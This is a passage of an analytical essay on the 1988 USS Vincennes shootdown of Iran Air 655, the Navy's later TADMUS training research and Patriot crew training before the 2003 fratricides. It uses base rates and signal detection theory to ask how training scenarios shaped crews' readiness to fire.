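Iranian fighters flew 25 two-plane patrols between 2 and 15 June, nearly two a day. Fogarty did not name the aircraft type, but the planes were probably F-4s, since the F-14s had not yet arrived. From 25 June to 2 July, F-14s flew one patrol a day. The table counts each patrol as one track and assumes that all of them went out over the water.

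| Flights counted in a day | Fighters' share, F-14 patrol only | Fighters' share, adding two-plane patrols at the June rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial flights through Oman's center, plus the fighters | 0.4% | 1% |
| Scheduled civil departures from Bandar Abbas, plus the fighters | 14% | 32% |
| Only those departures bound over the Gulf | 50% | 74% |

The last row is closest to what the crew knew. Before considering any other evidence, they could reasonably have thought the aircraft was at least as likely to be a fighter as an airliner, even without hostile-heavy training.

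But a fighter on patrol is not an attacker, and the decision to fire depended on the share of attackers. On a quiet day in June there were 2.8 patrols, each with at most a 2.4% chance of attacking. That gives at most about one attacker for every 15 flights of the airliner, so the chance that such a departure was an attacker was no more than about 6%. A day with fighting is a better comparison. On 18 April, when American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms, 11 F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas. One ignored warnings and closed on USS Wainwright, which damaged it with missiles. If that F-4 counts as an attacker, a repeat of 18 April on a Sunday would produce one attacker and one airliner. A single day is weak evidence, but using 18 April instead of a quiet June day raises the probability from at most about 6% to 50%.

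Rogers's ship was in a surface battle on 3 July, so he had good reason to use the April comparison. Headquarters had also warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. The aircraft's timing also seemed to fit a fighter, because the F-14 patrol had begun at 07:00 on three of the previous four days.

The airliner's 27-minute delay is more ambiguous. An aircraft appearing that late was less likely to be an airliner than one appearing at 06:20, when a flight was due. But flights are often late, and a crew that had not yet seen the morning flight to Dubai leave should still have been expecting it. The findings do not mention anyone asking whether it had already left.

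With the odds anywhere near even, the other signs should have mattered a great deal, and many of those that worried Rogers could not separate an attacker from an airliner:

- The aircraft was flying toward the ship. But the surface battle had taken the Vincennes to within a mile of the airway's centerline, so any airliner on that route would have done the same.
- It did not answer. The force's own briefing for arriving ships warned that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would respond on the military distress frequency. On the civil one, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, only a single warning, sent by the Sides, was clearly addressed to this aircraft.
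- It was about three miles off the centerline. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the display showed it as a single line, drawn slightly out of place.

The steady climb and the Mode 3 code suggested an airliner, though neither was conclusive, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and routes. The speed was consistent with an Airbus in a climb or an F-14 on patrol, but well below the 500 to 550 knots of an F-14 making an interception.

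### Rival explanations

The IFF error contributed more to the outcome than any other single event. A Mode 2 code that F-14s were known to use would persuade almost any crew that the aircraft was an F-14, whatever they had practiced on. Suppose an F-14 with Mode 2 switched on answers 90% of queries, and a stray Mode 2 reply appears on 1% of queries to an airliner. One reply then makes the odds of an F-14 90 times higher.

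The crew's failure to drop the idea afterward is harder to excuse. On the same assumptions, each query without a Mode 2 reply divides the odds by about ten, so two such queries cancel out the first reply. The ship's system automatically queried tracks every minute and never received Mode 2 from Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator said that he had queried the aircraft again and received only Mode 3. A pilot can switch a transponder mode off, so the missing replies are weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Still, if the crew's expectations distorted their judgment, they most likely did so at this stage.

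Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist wrote that the announcement of Mode 2 was a positive and authoritative identification, and that the air defense team was convinced from then on. Crowe thought the team would probably have acted the same way without it. A better IFF panel might have saved the airliner if Crist was right. But if Crowe was right, the crew's starting assumptions were enough to lead them to shoot it down. In that case, training is more likely to have contributed, as are the standing rule, the intelligence warnings and the battle.

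Rogers had organized his team in a way that removed a check on such errors. For the Gulf, he had moved the main responsibility for air defense to an officer sitting beside him, who also had to keep headquarters informed by radio. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have supervised the air picture, became largely a console operator. According to the console record, he repeatedly pressed the wrong button while trying to select a missile. Fogarty thought the petty officer who reported the descent had begun to act as a leader because he considered the coordinator weak. Rogers's adviser passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that he had found these men reliable when he worked with them before and had no reason to doubt them.

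Training could have mattered even if it didn't teach anyone to expect attackers. In a hostile-heavy exercise, even hasty reports of "hostile" are usually right, so officers may come to rely on operators they have seldom seen deal with a harmless aircraft. The adviser's testimony fits this account, although he may have trusted his men for many other reasons.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on the surface battle. One of his two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear had sent books and equipment flying in the control room. A rushed crew makes mistakes after any kind of training. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, however, Rogers had created much of this time pressure himself by driving north at top speed for half an hour and following the boats into Iranian waters.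 The article also quotes a letter from a man who had helped run tactical war games that Rogers attended, and who remembered him as a difficult student who habitually violated the rules of engagement. The man wrote the letter after the shootdown, so hindsight may have affected his memory. If he was right, the captain's temperament would explain much of what might otherwise be blamed on the training scenarios.

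The attack on USS Stark in 1987 made failing to stop an attacker seem worse. Afterwards, commanders received rules stressing that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Under signal detection theory, a captain who judges a missile hit on his ship three times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft should fire once he thinks the chance of an attack is above 25%. Rogers could therefore have estimated the share of attackers perfectly and still fired. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the main reasons for Rogers's decision.

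All three reviewing officers concluded that Rogers had acted properly on the information he had. They judged his decision against the rules of engagement, and none of them estimated how many aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas were civil. Their conclusion therefore does not show that the fault lay only in what his team told him, or that his own expectations were irrelevant. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the boats "until proved otherwise", which puts the burden of proof on the airliner. Fogarty conceded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's system.

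### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and a data link gave its crew much the same picture. Carlson heard that the track was an F-14 and had his crew point the ship's missile radar at it. The aircraft did not react. An airliner would not be expected to, since airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar. Carlson saw that the aircraft was climbing, fairly slow and not using its own radar. He also knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. He judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

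By his own account, Carlson concluded that even an F-14 behaving like this was not attacking. He did not reject the F-14 label, although Cox writes that he took the aircraft for an airliner. Carlson separated "military" from "hostile", which the team on the Vincennes did not do. He gave this account four years later, when he was a public critic of Rogers, but it largely agrees with the reasons he gave Fogarty in July 1988.

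Some of Carlson's crew went further, recognizing the Mode 3 code as commercial and identifying the track as the "haj" flight, the sailors' name for this regular service. Two of them said they had told the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember being told. Carlson learned of their conclusion only after the Vincennes had shot the airliner down. He had kept his own doubts to himself because he assumed that the crew of a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team must know something he did not.

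The comparison shows that a Navy crew could read this track correctly, so Navy training did not make the error inevitable. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any particular exercise, because there is no public record of how many harmless aircraft the crew of the Sides had practiced on. The Sides was also in a different situation. It was not in a gun battle, the aircraft was not flying straight at it, and nobody aboard had seen a Mode 2 reply. Carlson could use a stricter criterion for judging the aircraft hostile because a mistake was less likely to kill his own crew.

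The direct evidence that exercises had taught the Vincennes's crew to expect attackers is therefore weak. Rogers gave the investigators 16 considerations behind his decision, and none of them was an exercise. He and his adviser spoke of the F-14s' move to Bandar Abbas, the April battle, the holiday warning and what they had heard from their own team. People rarely notice where their habits come from, so exercises may still have played a part, but these recent events would explain the expectation on their own. There is a stronger case that the crew lacked the skill to tell an airliner from an attacker by altitude, route and civil codes. They had hardly practiced this in their recorded exercises, and on 3 July they had to do it in a few minutes.

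### Training among airliners

Fogarty's recommendations address this mixture of causes. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large displays, look for a way to make the IFF panel follow the selected aircraft, and strengthen the position of the anti-air warfare coordinator. In Recommendation D.1, which dealt with the scenarios, he wrote that if ships had to operate in a limited conflict among commercial aircraft, "we must train to that environment, real or simulated". He asked the Chief of Naval Operations to develop a common set of identification rules for crowded skies and build them into the training of whole battle groups.

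He also suggested two changes to the exercises that would give crews practice in holding their fire. In live missile firings, some of the incoming drones could fly like airliners, with the proper IFF modes and codes, close to drones that represented attackers. Alternatively, the aircraft that normally played the enemy could play airliners.

The recommendation did not specify what share of the drones should be harmless. It also called for rules on attackers using airliners as cover and on airliners flying suicide missions. These were reasonable fears in the Gulf, but including them left scenario writers free to make the airliner in an exercise hostile too.

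## Naval training after 1988: putting airliners and ambiguous tracks into scenarios

Within weeks of the shootdown, the Navy announced changes to the drills crews ran on the way to the Gulf. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that they now expected ships' training scripts to include dilemmas like that of Flight 655. Crews would practice reading airline schedules and tuning in at short notice to civil air traffic control channels for clues to an aircraft's identity. The schedule practice addressed a mistake made on the Vincennes, where a petty officer had checked a schedule and missed the flight.

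Crews would also keep using passing airliners and merchant ships as unwitting players in their "What If?" games. An airliner overhead gave them a real radar track for free, and in a busy area such tracks would appear about as often as they do in service. The role airliners played in the game determined whether crews learned that they are usually harmless.

These were plans, and some of the Navy's own experts had little part in them. Captain John Heidt ran the war games center at the Naval War College, but the leaders of the Gulf force had not asked his staff for help. Demand at the center was already rising for simulations of conflicts short of war, with civilians nearby.

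### From the hearings to a research program

Five psychologists from the American Psychological Association testified to Congress about the shootdown. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) quotes the panel's conclusion, from one of the association's publications, that "predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress", compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to it. The quoted conclusion does not mention expectancy, the tendency to perceive what one already expects, so it does not support the idea that hostile-heavy drills misled the crew.

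The emphasis on stress carried over into the Navy's main research response, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which began around 1990. A laboratory in San Diego worked mostly on displays and decision aids, and one in Orlando on training. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) described a plan to test whether experienced air defense officers were prone to confirmation bias, and cited Fogarty's passage on scenario fulfillment as a possible example. The program treated expectation as a weakness in reasoning that better displays and training might correct. It did not plan to test whether the mix of aircraft in earlier exercises had produced the expectation.

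### Scenarios built backward from a decision

In event-based training, the designer first chooses a decision for the crew to practice, then an event that forces them to make it, then a way to measure their performance. The designer adds the rest of the traffic last. Stretton and Johnston's *Scenario-Based Training* calls the events that force decisions "tactically significant" and the others "background". Instructors using this method know in advance what to watch for, but they had little software to help them. Of the more than 20 training systems the paper reviewed, only one formally linked its training objectives to events.

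The method makes it easy to neglect ordinary airliners, because an aircraft that the crew can dismiss at a glance produces no decision to measure. Designers then put it in the background or leave it out. They can avoid this by making "leave this aircraft alone" one of the decisions the crew practices.

According to Hutchins and Duffy, the rules of engagement in TADMUS's nine short air defense scenarios, or vignettes, would sometimes permit a crew to fire when the appropriate response was to hold fire. The vignettes took place in the Persian Gulf, with heavy neutral and friendly traffic. Several countries that started out friendly had reasons to change sides, and all parties used similar equipment, so a crew could not tell whose aircraft it was from its type alone.

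Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study Initial Design*, describes the first vignette. The crew's cruiser is escorting USS La Salle. An aircraft emerges from behind Iran's central mountains at 8,000 feet, on an erratic course that will take it within about five nautical miles of the La Salle. It does not answer challenges. The crew then intercepts a distress call in which the pilot claims to be an Iraqi escaping from internment in Iran. At 32 miles, less than five minutes away, the aircraft has descended to 5,000 feet and is heading for the La Salle at 400 knots. This is the crew's last chance to react. (Riffenburgh credits the script to a Will Rogers, without saying whether he was the former captain of the Vincennes.)

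The designers deliberately left the endings open. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) explains that in many real incidents an aircraft comes close to embarrass or watch a ship and then flies away, and the scenarios ended the same way. The open endings also discouraged crews from carrying lessons from one vignette into the next, which is sensible in an experiment. But people learn a decision criterion partly by finding out when they were wrong. A crew that fired in one of these vignettes would not learn whether the aircraft had meant any harm, so the exercise could do little to correct a habit of firing too readily.

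The proposed scoring had a related weakness. Experienced officers would assign a value to every reading of the situation at each decision point. In Riffenburgh's example, the best reading earned 10 points and the worst lost 20. He wanted these values to reflect what trained officers typically decide, and said they were not meant to establish the right decision. If those officers had learned their criterion in hostile-heavy exercises, a crew with the same criterion would earn full marks.

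### How experienced teams performed

The San Diego laboratory linked six personal computers to simulate the main air defense positions on an Aegis cruiser. In ten pilot sessions, Hutchins and Kowalski counted almost 150 errors. The most common, with 33 cases, was losing the overall tactical picture. Teams gave a standard warning late ten times and prematurely twice. In one scenario, people repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile. Dotterway suspected a similar confusion of numbers on the Vincennes.

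Only one team turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would turn with it. This is a good test, because an airliner will normally keep to its route and an attacker has to follow its target. It could have been especially useful to a ship under an airway.

A second experiment focused on the two people who decide whether to fire: the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons under the captain. Six pairs of experienced officers worked through four scenarios, with Navy personnel playing the rest of the team. Hutchins and colleagues found a mean of 14 tactically significant errors, and the officers took only half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Twice they wrongly fired on a Mirage F-1 fighter. Hutchins and colleagues counted these as errors because the officers had not identified the aircraft in one case and had not warned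 it in the other, not necessarily because it was harmless. The experiment measured how well officers followed procedure, not how often they raised false alarms.

The baseline tests also found something close to scenario fulfillment. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that some officers kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of new information, but it doesn't say how many. Still, this is evidence that experienced officers can hold on to an expectation against the data, even in a laboratory where they are in no danger.

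A second, more debatable bias on their list was judging a track by information other than its own data, such as old intelligence or how the officer had assessed similar tracks. This is a mistake if the intelligence is out of date. But the base rate also comes from other tracks, and Bayes' rule requires a crew to use it.

### The decision aid

The San Diego team built a display to help with both memory and bias. One panel plotted a track's altitude and range over time, and an arrow showed the same trend, so an officer could see at a glance whether the aircraft was climbing. The Vincennes had no such display when the petty officer reported that Flight 655 was descending.

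Another panel, called "Basis for Assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current judgment of a track as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. It also listed missing evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept the judgment. For instance, treating a track as a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon. An officer who saw this assumption listed might send a friendly aircraft to check.

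Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added, in varied order. All four scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many tracks, a good number of them highly ambiguous. At set points, the experimenters asked which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not toward the end. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but they did not issue warnings to more tracks or illuminate more of them with radar.

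The aid seems to have reduced misses. Better awareness is a more likely explanation than greater suspicion, which would be expected to increase warnings too. The effect on false alarms is unknown because the published results do not include a count of harmless aircraft that teams fired on or prepared to fire on. After using the evidence panel in two scenarios, officers rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the experimenters could not measure what each panel contributed.

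The tested version also had a panel that compared a track with a template for known threats. This comparison gives only half of a likelihood ratio. The other half is how likely a harmless aircraft is to fit the same template, and an airliner might fit it almost as well as an attacker. Officers did not much like the panel, and the designers dropped it.

### Teaching officers to doubt an assessment

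*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes training that taught officers to turn an assessment into a story. If they thought an aircraft was attacking, they had to explain why it would attack that target, why the enemy would use that type of aircraft, and how it had found the ship. The officers then looked for evidence that did not fit the story and counted how many assumptions they needed to explain it away. In one exercise, they imagined that a crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, and had to work out how the same evidence could have arisen.

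One of the real incidents behind the course illustrates the method. A slow, low aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer IFF. The air defense officer tried to explain why an attacker would fly so slowly. He reasoned that it was not searching for the ship by eye, because it flew straight, or by radar, because it was not transmitting. It also did not seem to know where the ship was, because it was not heading directly for it. The only explanation left was that it might fire blind, which he thought unlikely, so he held fire and warned it with his fire control radar. The aircraft switched on its transponder and gave a friendly reply.

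Cohen and colleagues tested the course on 60 officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School. Forty took 90 minutes of training, while 20 controls heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. Afterward, the trained officers identified 52% more evidence that conflicted with an assessment. In one of two test scenarios, 77% of the trained officers agreed with the retired officer who had designed it, compared with 43% of the controls. In the other scenario, the training made no difference to agreement. A second study, of 35 officers tested before and after longer training, found a similar pattern but had no control group.

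The training helped in one scenario, in which an aircraft might have been on a search-and-rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Officers in the control group more often judged tracks hostile, and trained officers more often offered to help with the rescue, although the differences in the two groups' actions were not statistically significant. Of the program's experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that training can reduce false alarms. But the result comes from a single scenario, and the "correct" answer was its designer's opinion.

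The course did not teach officers to start from the base rate. Cohen and colleagues objected to using probability theory as a guide, arguing that nobody can plan against an aircraft that is "70% hostile". A captain must choose one course of action, but he can still use the probability to decide how convincing a story of attack must be before he fires.

### Ambiguous tracks and realistic proportions

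Adding ambiguous tracks to a scenario lets a crew practice telling attackers from harmless aircraft, which should improve their sensitivity. Matching the proportion of attackers to that in the area of operations is a separate change, which shows the crew how much evidence to require before calling a track hostile. A crew could practice on hundreds of ambiguous tracks and still learn the wrong criterion if half of them were attackers. If mistaking a harmless aircraft for an attacker is as bad as the reverse, the required likelihood ratio is 1 when half the tracks are attackers, but about 16 when 6% are.

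TADMUS clearly made the first change, and its heavy neutral traffic partly made the second. Hutchins and Kowalski put the usual background traffic in the Gulf at 120 to 180 ships and aircraft at once. The scenarios for the six pairs of officers contained 11 to 14 "contacts of interest" in about 25 minutes, as well as numerous background contacts. Added to normal Gulf traffic, the contacts of interest would have made up 6% to 10% of the total. The share of attackers among them matters more for the decision to fire, but that share was undefined in scenarios where an aircraft's intent was never established.

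The pace was also much faster than normal. In June 1988, all the American ships in the Gulf together challenged about five aircraft a day. If most of the contacts of interest were aircraft, one scenario presented as many doubtful tracks in 25 minutes as the whole force encountered in two or three days.

Cohen and colleagues moved further from real traffic. They removed tracks from their practice scenarios and made the intent of some of the remaining ones less certain. In their tests, nearly every track was labeled "unknown" and did not answer IFF. This suits a course on reasoning but would give a crew a poor idea of what usually flies over the Gulf.

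Full realism would be impractical. If one aircraft in a thousand attacks, a crew has to watch about a thousand tracks to practice against a single attacker. Training would take much less time if scenarios matched the real share of attackers only among tracks that need a decision. If that share were 6%, the upper estimate for flights out over the Gulf from Bandar Abbas on a quiet day in June 1988, a crew would meet about 16 harmless but doubtful tracks for every attacker. This would take 30 to 40 minutes at the pace of the TADMUS scenarios.

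There seems to be no public count of harmless aircraft in fleet exercises between 1988 and 2003, so there seems to be no evidence that the Navy made this second change at sea. TADMUS did produce tools meant for ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris described a self-paced trainer based on the program. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned research on combining the program's training with its decision aid.

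The Navy was shifting the work of writing scenarios from specialists ashore to trainers aboard ship, some of them novices. Stretton and Johnston designed software that would let these trainers set the density and ambiguity of tracks separately and add commercial aircraft as background. But the size of the opposing force was to depend partly on how much stress the trainer wanted to create.

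## How Patriot crews were trained and tested between 1991 and 2003

The Army fielded Patriot in 1985 to shoot down airplanes and helicopters. While the Navy was adding ambiguous tracks to its scenarios, ballistic missiles were becoming Patriot's main target, and by 2003 crews prepared mostly for them. A Patriot battery has a radar, eight launchers and a van called the engagement control station, where the crew watches the tracks and controls the missiles. Another van, at battalion level, coordinates several batteries.

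### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

Upgrades fielded in 1988 and 1990 gave Patriot a limited defense against tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that coast to their targets after a brief rocket burn. Ash, Coard and colleagues (1996) describe these upgrades in their *Test and Evaluation Plan* for a later version of Patriot. Iraq's Scud attacks during the 1991 Gulf War made this defense a priority. The Pentagon had invested $3 billion since the war to improve it, according to Government Executive's 2003 news report *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

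Written doctrine changed less. The US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) still assigned Patriot to defend against every kind of airborne threat, from very low to high altitude. The manual called ballistic missiles "perhaps the most alarming air threat" outside the old European theater, but warned that even a small enemy air force could cause serious trouble for an arriving American force. It also described enemy airplanes as a lasting priority for the US Air Force. Under this doctrine, then, Patriot crews still had to be ready to fight aircraft in airspace they shared with friendly fighters.

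In practice, Patriot crews had less and less reason to prepare for encounters with aircraft. Commanders had kept Patriot on permanent hold against aircraft in 1991, so crews' combat experience came from firing at missiles. After the 2003 invasion, the Army's center for lessons learned prepared a briefing on friendly fire, which Government Executive obtained. The briefing said that the officers who control Patriot's fire had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air picture had "atrophied". It described tracking both friendly and enemy aircraft as critical.

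This is the most direct official statement of what the crews had not practiced enough, but it is one line in a set of slides and gives no figures for the hours crews spent on each kind of target. It also describes a different fault, a focus on missiles rather than on hostile aircraft. A crew that sees only missiles in training does not learn to expect hostile airplanes, but it may well learn to assume that anything the software labels a missile is one.

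That lesson became more dangerous as the software gained more categories. The 1996 upgrade used flight profiles and other data to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions and so threaten the battery itself. The new category also gave the software another way to misclassify an aircraft as a missile. In 2003 Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and shot down both.

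### Why missile defense favors automatic operation

An airplane flying six nautical miles a minute takes more than five minutes to cover 60 kilometers. A ballistic missile traveling at 1.5 kilometers a second covers the same distance in 40 seconds. The interceptor needs part of that time for its own flight, so a crew facing several missiles at once has only seconds for each.

Patriot therefore has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the targets and recommends engagements, but an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at any track that meets its rules unless the operator stops it. Ash and colleagues scheduled the semi-automatic mode for aircraft and the automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

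If the crew hesitates, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode. In automatic mode, the software and the settings the crew chose before the track appeared also mostly determine the decision criterion. The crew's expectations then matter mainly because they affect whether anyone intervenes.

This arrangement makes sense for a heavy missile attack, because few friendly objects follow a ballistic path and wasting an interceptor does far less harm than letting a chemical warhead through. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating protocol had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this approach to be designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly matched to the war in 2003.

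The general commanding Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense, asked John Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, to study how the force had come to work this way. Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) argued that operators had gradually gone from controlling the system to supervising it, while their training stayed much the same. He wrote with hindsight, knowing which errors he had to explain, but he also drew on test reports written long before the war.

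*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes a known "Catch-22" of supervising automated systems. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than people can, then leave a person to notice when the machine is wrong. People are poor at this kind of monitoring, and a Patriot crew also had very little time for it. According to Hawley, the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

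Hardly anyone can work out from scratch in ten seconds whether a supposed missile is an airplane. The crew has a much better chance if it was already following the aircraft before the software classified it as a threat, because missiles do not cruise for several minutes along a return route. To do this, the crew must be aware of all air tracks, and according to the Army's briefing, that awareness had faded.

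### How crews qualified

Patriot crews qualified through a series of "gunnery tables", or groups of tasks of increasing difficulty. The first four tables tested individual soldiers, and the other eight tested crews. Hawley and Mares reproduce the program of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment. They published it in 2007, but its sample forms are from 1994, so it is probably a fair but inexact guide to practice before the 2003 war.

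| Certification | Deadline after joining the unit | Simulated air battle |
|---|---|---|
| Table IV (individual) | 90 days | Low intensity, level 5 |
| Table VIII (crew) | 180 days | Medium intensity, level 11 |
| Table XII (crew) | 270 days | High intensity, level 16 |

Crews fought the simulated battles on their battery's own equipment, and software put the simulated tracks on the screens. The sample crew has a tactical control officer (who runs the engagement), an assistant and a communications operator. Each soldier needed a "Go" rating on every task for their position.

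The program's 12 tables contain 82 tasks, some of them repeated from one table to the next, and only 12 of the 82 are air battles. Most of the others concern moving the battery, setting it up, maintaining it, planning and reloading. These skills matter because a battery cannot defend anything until it is set up. The Army's testers also timed several of them, and had found an earlier version of Patriot too slow to set up, pack up and reload.

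The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticized the way crews were trained for air battles, which emphasized "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley and Mares agreed, adding that the range of actions in a routine drill is narrower and more predictable than in combat. Setting up a radar has a correct sequence, and doing it faster is better, but in an air battle speed is an advantage only if the target is really an enemy.

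Hawley found that the Army assessed individuals and units only on whether they performed routine drills satisfactorily, which led crews and commanders to believe they were ready for combat. He quotes a description of Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." This describes a liberal criterion, or a readiness to fire, which a crew could develop because most of its practice targets are hostile, because its instructors reward speed, or because it has never seen the software make a mistake.

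In an undated quotation in Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an unnamed Patriot platoon leader called the training battles unrealistic because too much happened at once, so that "all it trains you to do is just react". This is one person's opinion. Adding friendly aircraft would not correct the fault the officer described, because a crew facing a dozen attackers in a few minutes has no time to study the harmless tracks, however many there are.

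Reusing scenarios causes another problem. Hawley and Mares warn that after about three runs with the same scenario, trainees recognize it and begin to "game" it. A crew that remembers which tracks will attack can get a perfect score without weighing any evidence, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate in the exercise would not measure how well it could identify an unfamiliar aircraft.

The people Hawley's team interviewed often described Table VIII, the entry-level standard for crews, as a "learners permit". A crew at this level could handle a battle in which everything was what it appeared to be, but might struggle with an ambiguous one. The board of inquiry thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews who had reached only this standard.

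Inexperience may explain part of this. The battalion's crews had to pass Table VIII within about six months, whereas Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit service before it fully certified a Patriot tactical control officer. American air traffic controllers on long-distance routes took 28 to 40 months. Hawley also criticized the Army for placing inexperienced people in key positions in the vans. A new lieutenant with six months in the unit would probably identify aircraft poorly whatever mix of scenarios the training used.

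Live firings could not supply the practice in judgment that the drills lacked. In the 1996 test, Ash and colleagues planned for one battery to fire two missiles at two targets almost simultaneously. One target was a drone representing an enemy aircraft, and the other was a Patriot missile flown to imitate a ballistic missile. This was a good test of the equipment and the crew's procedures, but it did not test whether the crew could recognize a target it should leave alone, because both targets represented hostile ones.

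### How many tracks were friendly?

No public document seems to give the ratio of hostile to friendly tracks in the scenarios that Patriot crews trained on before 2003, and neither of Hawley's two reports includes one. The battalion's task list gives indirect evidence. It describes the targets in its air battles as hostile aircraft, ballistic missiles or "air-breathing threats", the Army's term for anything with an engine that needs air. None of the 82 tasks is to identify a friendly aircraft or hold fire on one. The closest tasks are learning the display symbols and processing the airspace orders that set out friendly routes.

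The task "Conduct Air Defense operations against hostile aircraft" could still have included friendly aircraft in the background. But this list had no separate item for failing a crew that shot one down, though an examiner might have failed the crew under the general standard for an air battle.

For the 1996 operational test, Ash and colleagues planned three 72-hour field exercises for a reduced battalion of three batteries. Real aircraft would fly past the batteries, some acting as attackers and others as friendly aircraft.

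| Type | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 154 | 20 |
| Helicopters | 18 | 8 |
| Drones | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 188 | 28 |

The planned base rate was therefore 87%, though the actual numbers may have differed. There was no category for civil aircraft, and every drone was hostile. The test was too small to have shaped the habits of the whole Patriot force, but it is evidence of the mix that Army testers thought suitable for a realistic exercise set in Southwest Asia.

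Friendly aircraft did count in the results, since one measure was the proportion of aircraft that the system correctly identified as friendly, hostile or unknown. But this measure combined both kinds of error, and there were so few friendly aircraft that the score could be high despite a large number of false alarms. Labeling every aircraft hostile, for example, would have scored 87%.

A crew with the 95% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate used earlier would make about 11 errors over 216 aircraft, nearly all of them misses. If it lowered its criterion to the best level for this mix, it would make only six or seven errors, and its combined score would rise from 95% to 97%. But its false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 14%, making it almost three times as likely to call a friendly aircraft hostile.

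Even separate scores would have left much uncertainty. If the system had identified all 28 friendly aircraft correctly, its true error rate could still have been as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Three batteries took part, so the testers may have had several identifications of each aircraft, but identifications of the same flight by identical equipment are not independent.

Identification was also secondary in the evaluation. The main question was whether the upgrade made Patriot more effective. Ash and colleagues would answer it by comparing the upgraded and older versions on four measures: the proportions of ballistic missiles and of other targets that the system evaluated correctly, and the proportions of each that it intercepted. The measure of friendly, hostile and unknown aircraft was only supporting evidence.

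The Army had a requirement that limited erroneous engagements, but the plan postponed it to a later test with newer software. One associated measure was the proportion of non-threatening objects that Patriot engaged, which is the information a tester needs about false alarms. The requirement lists decoys, spurious targets, artillery shells and friendly missiles but not friendly aircraft, though a tester could have chosen to include them.

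Hostile tracks probably made up most of what crews had to judge in certification battles. The task list and the 1996 plan both support this, and a scenario writer who wants a "high-intensity" battle will tend to add attackers. This is less certain for training as a whole, because Patriot batteries also served in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait between the two wars, where nearly all the aircraft they could see were friendly or civil. Crews who had served there knew that most aircraft were harmless, so if hostile-heavy drills affected them, it was by shaping what they did under pressure.

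### Warnings before the war

The encrypted Mode 4 IFF was supposed to protect friendly aircraft in this crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in 2003, and that this was "not exactly a surprise", because it had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never won enough support to be fixed thoroughly.

The Army's lessons-learned briefing reached a similar conclusion about earlier exercises and tests in Southwest Asia. Too few aircraft had been positively identified, and there were "too many points of failure". The number of queries had overwhelmed some transponders. Communications were also a bottleneck, so some units at times lacked the shared air picture.

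These failures make a missing reply weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. In the earlier example, where 95% of friendly military aircraft answered correctly, silence had a likelihood ratio of 20. If only 70% answer, the ratio is 3.3. A crew can learn this from exercises in which friendly aircraft often fail to answer, if someone tells the crew afterward which silent aircraft were friendly. A crew that trains in simulated battles where friendly aircraft always reply will learn to treat silence as near proof of an attack.

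Philip Coyle, who approved the 1996 test plan when he was the Pentagon's director of operational testing, told Government Executive that joint tests had revealed communications problems in identifying aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. In a 1995 report, he had traced some of these problems to the services' different message formats and methods of matching tracks. Coyle said identification "clearly was not a priority" in developing the equipment and should have been.

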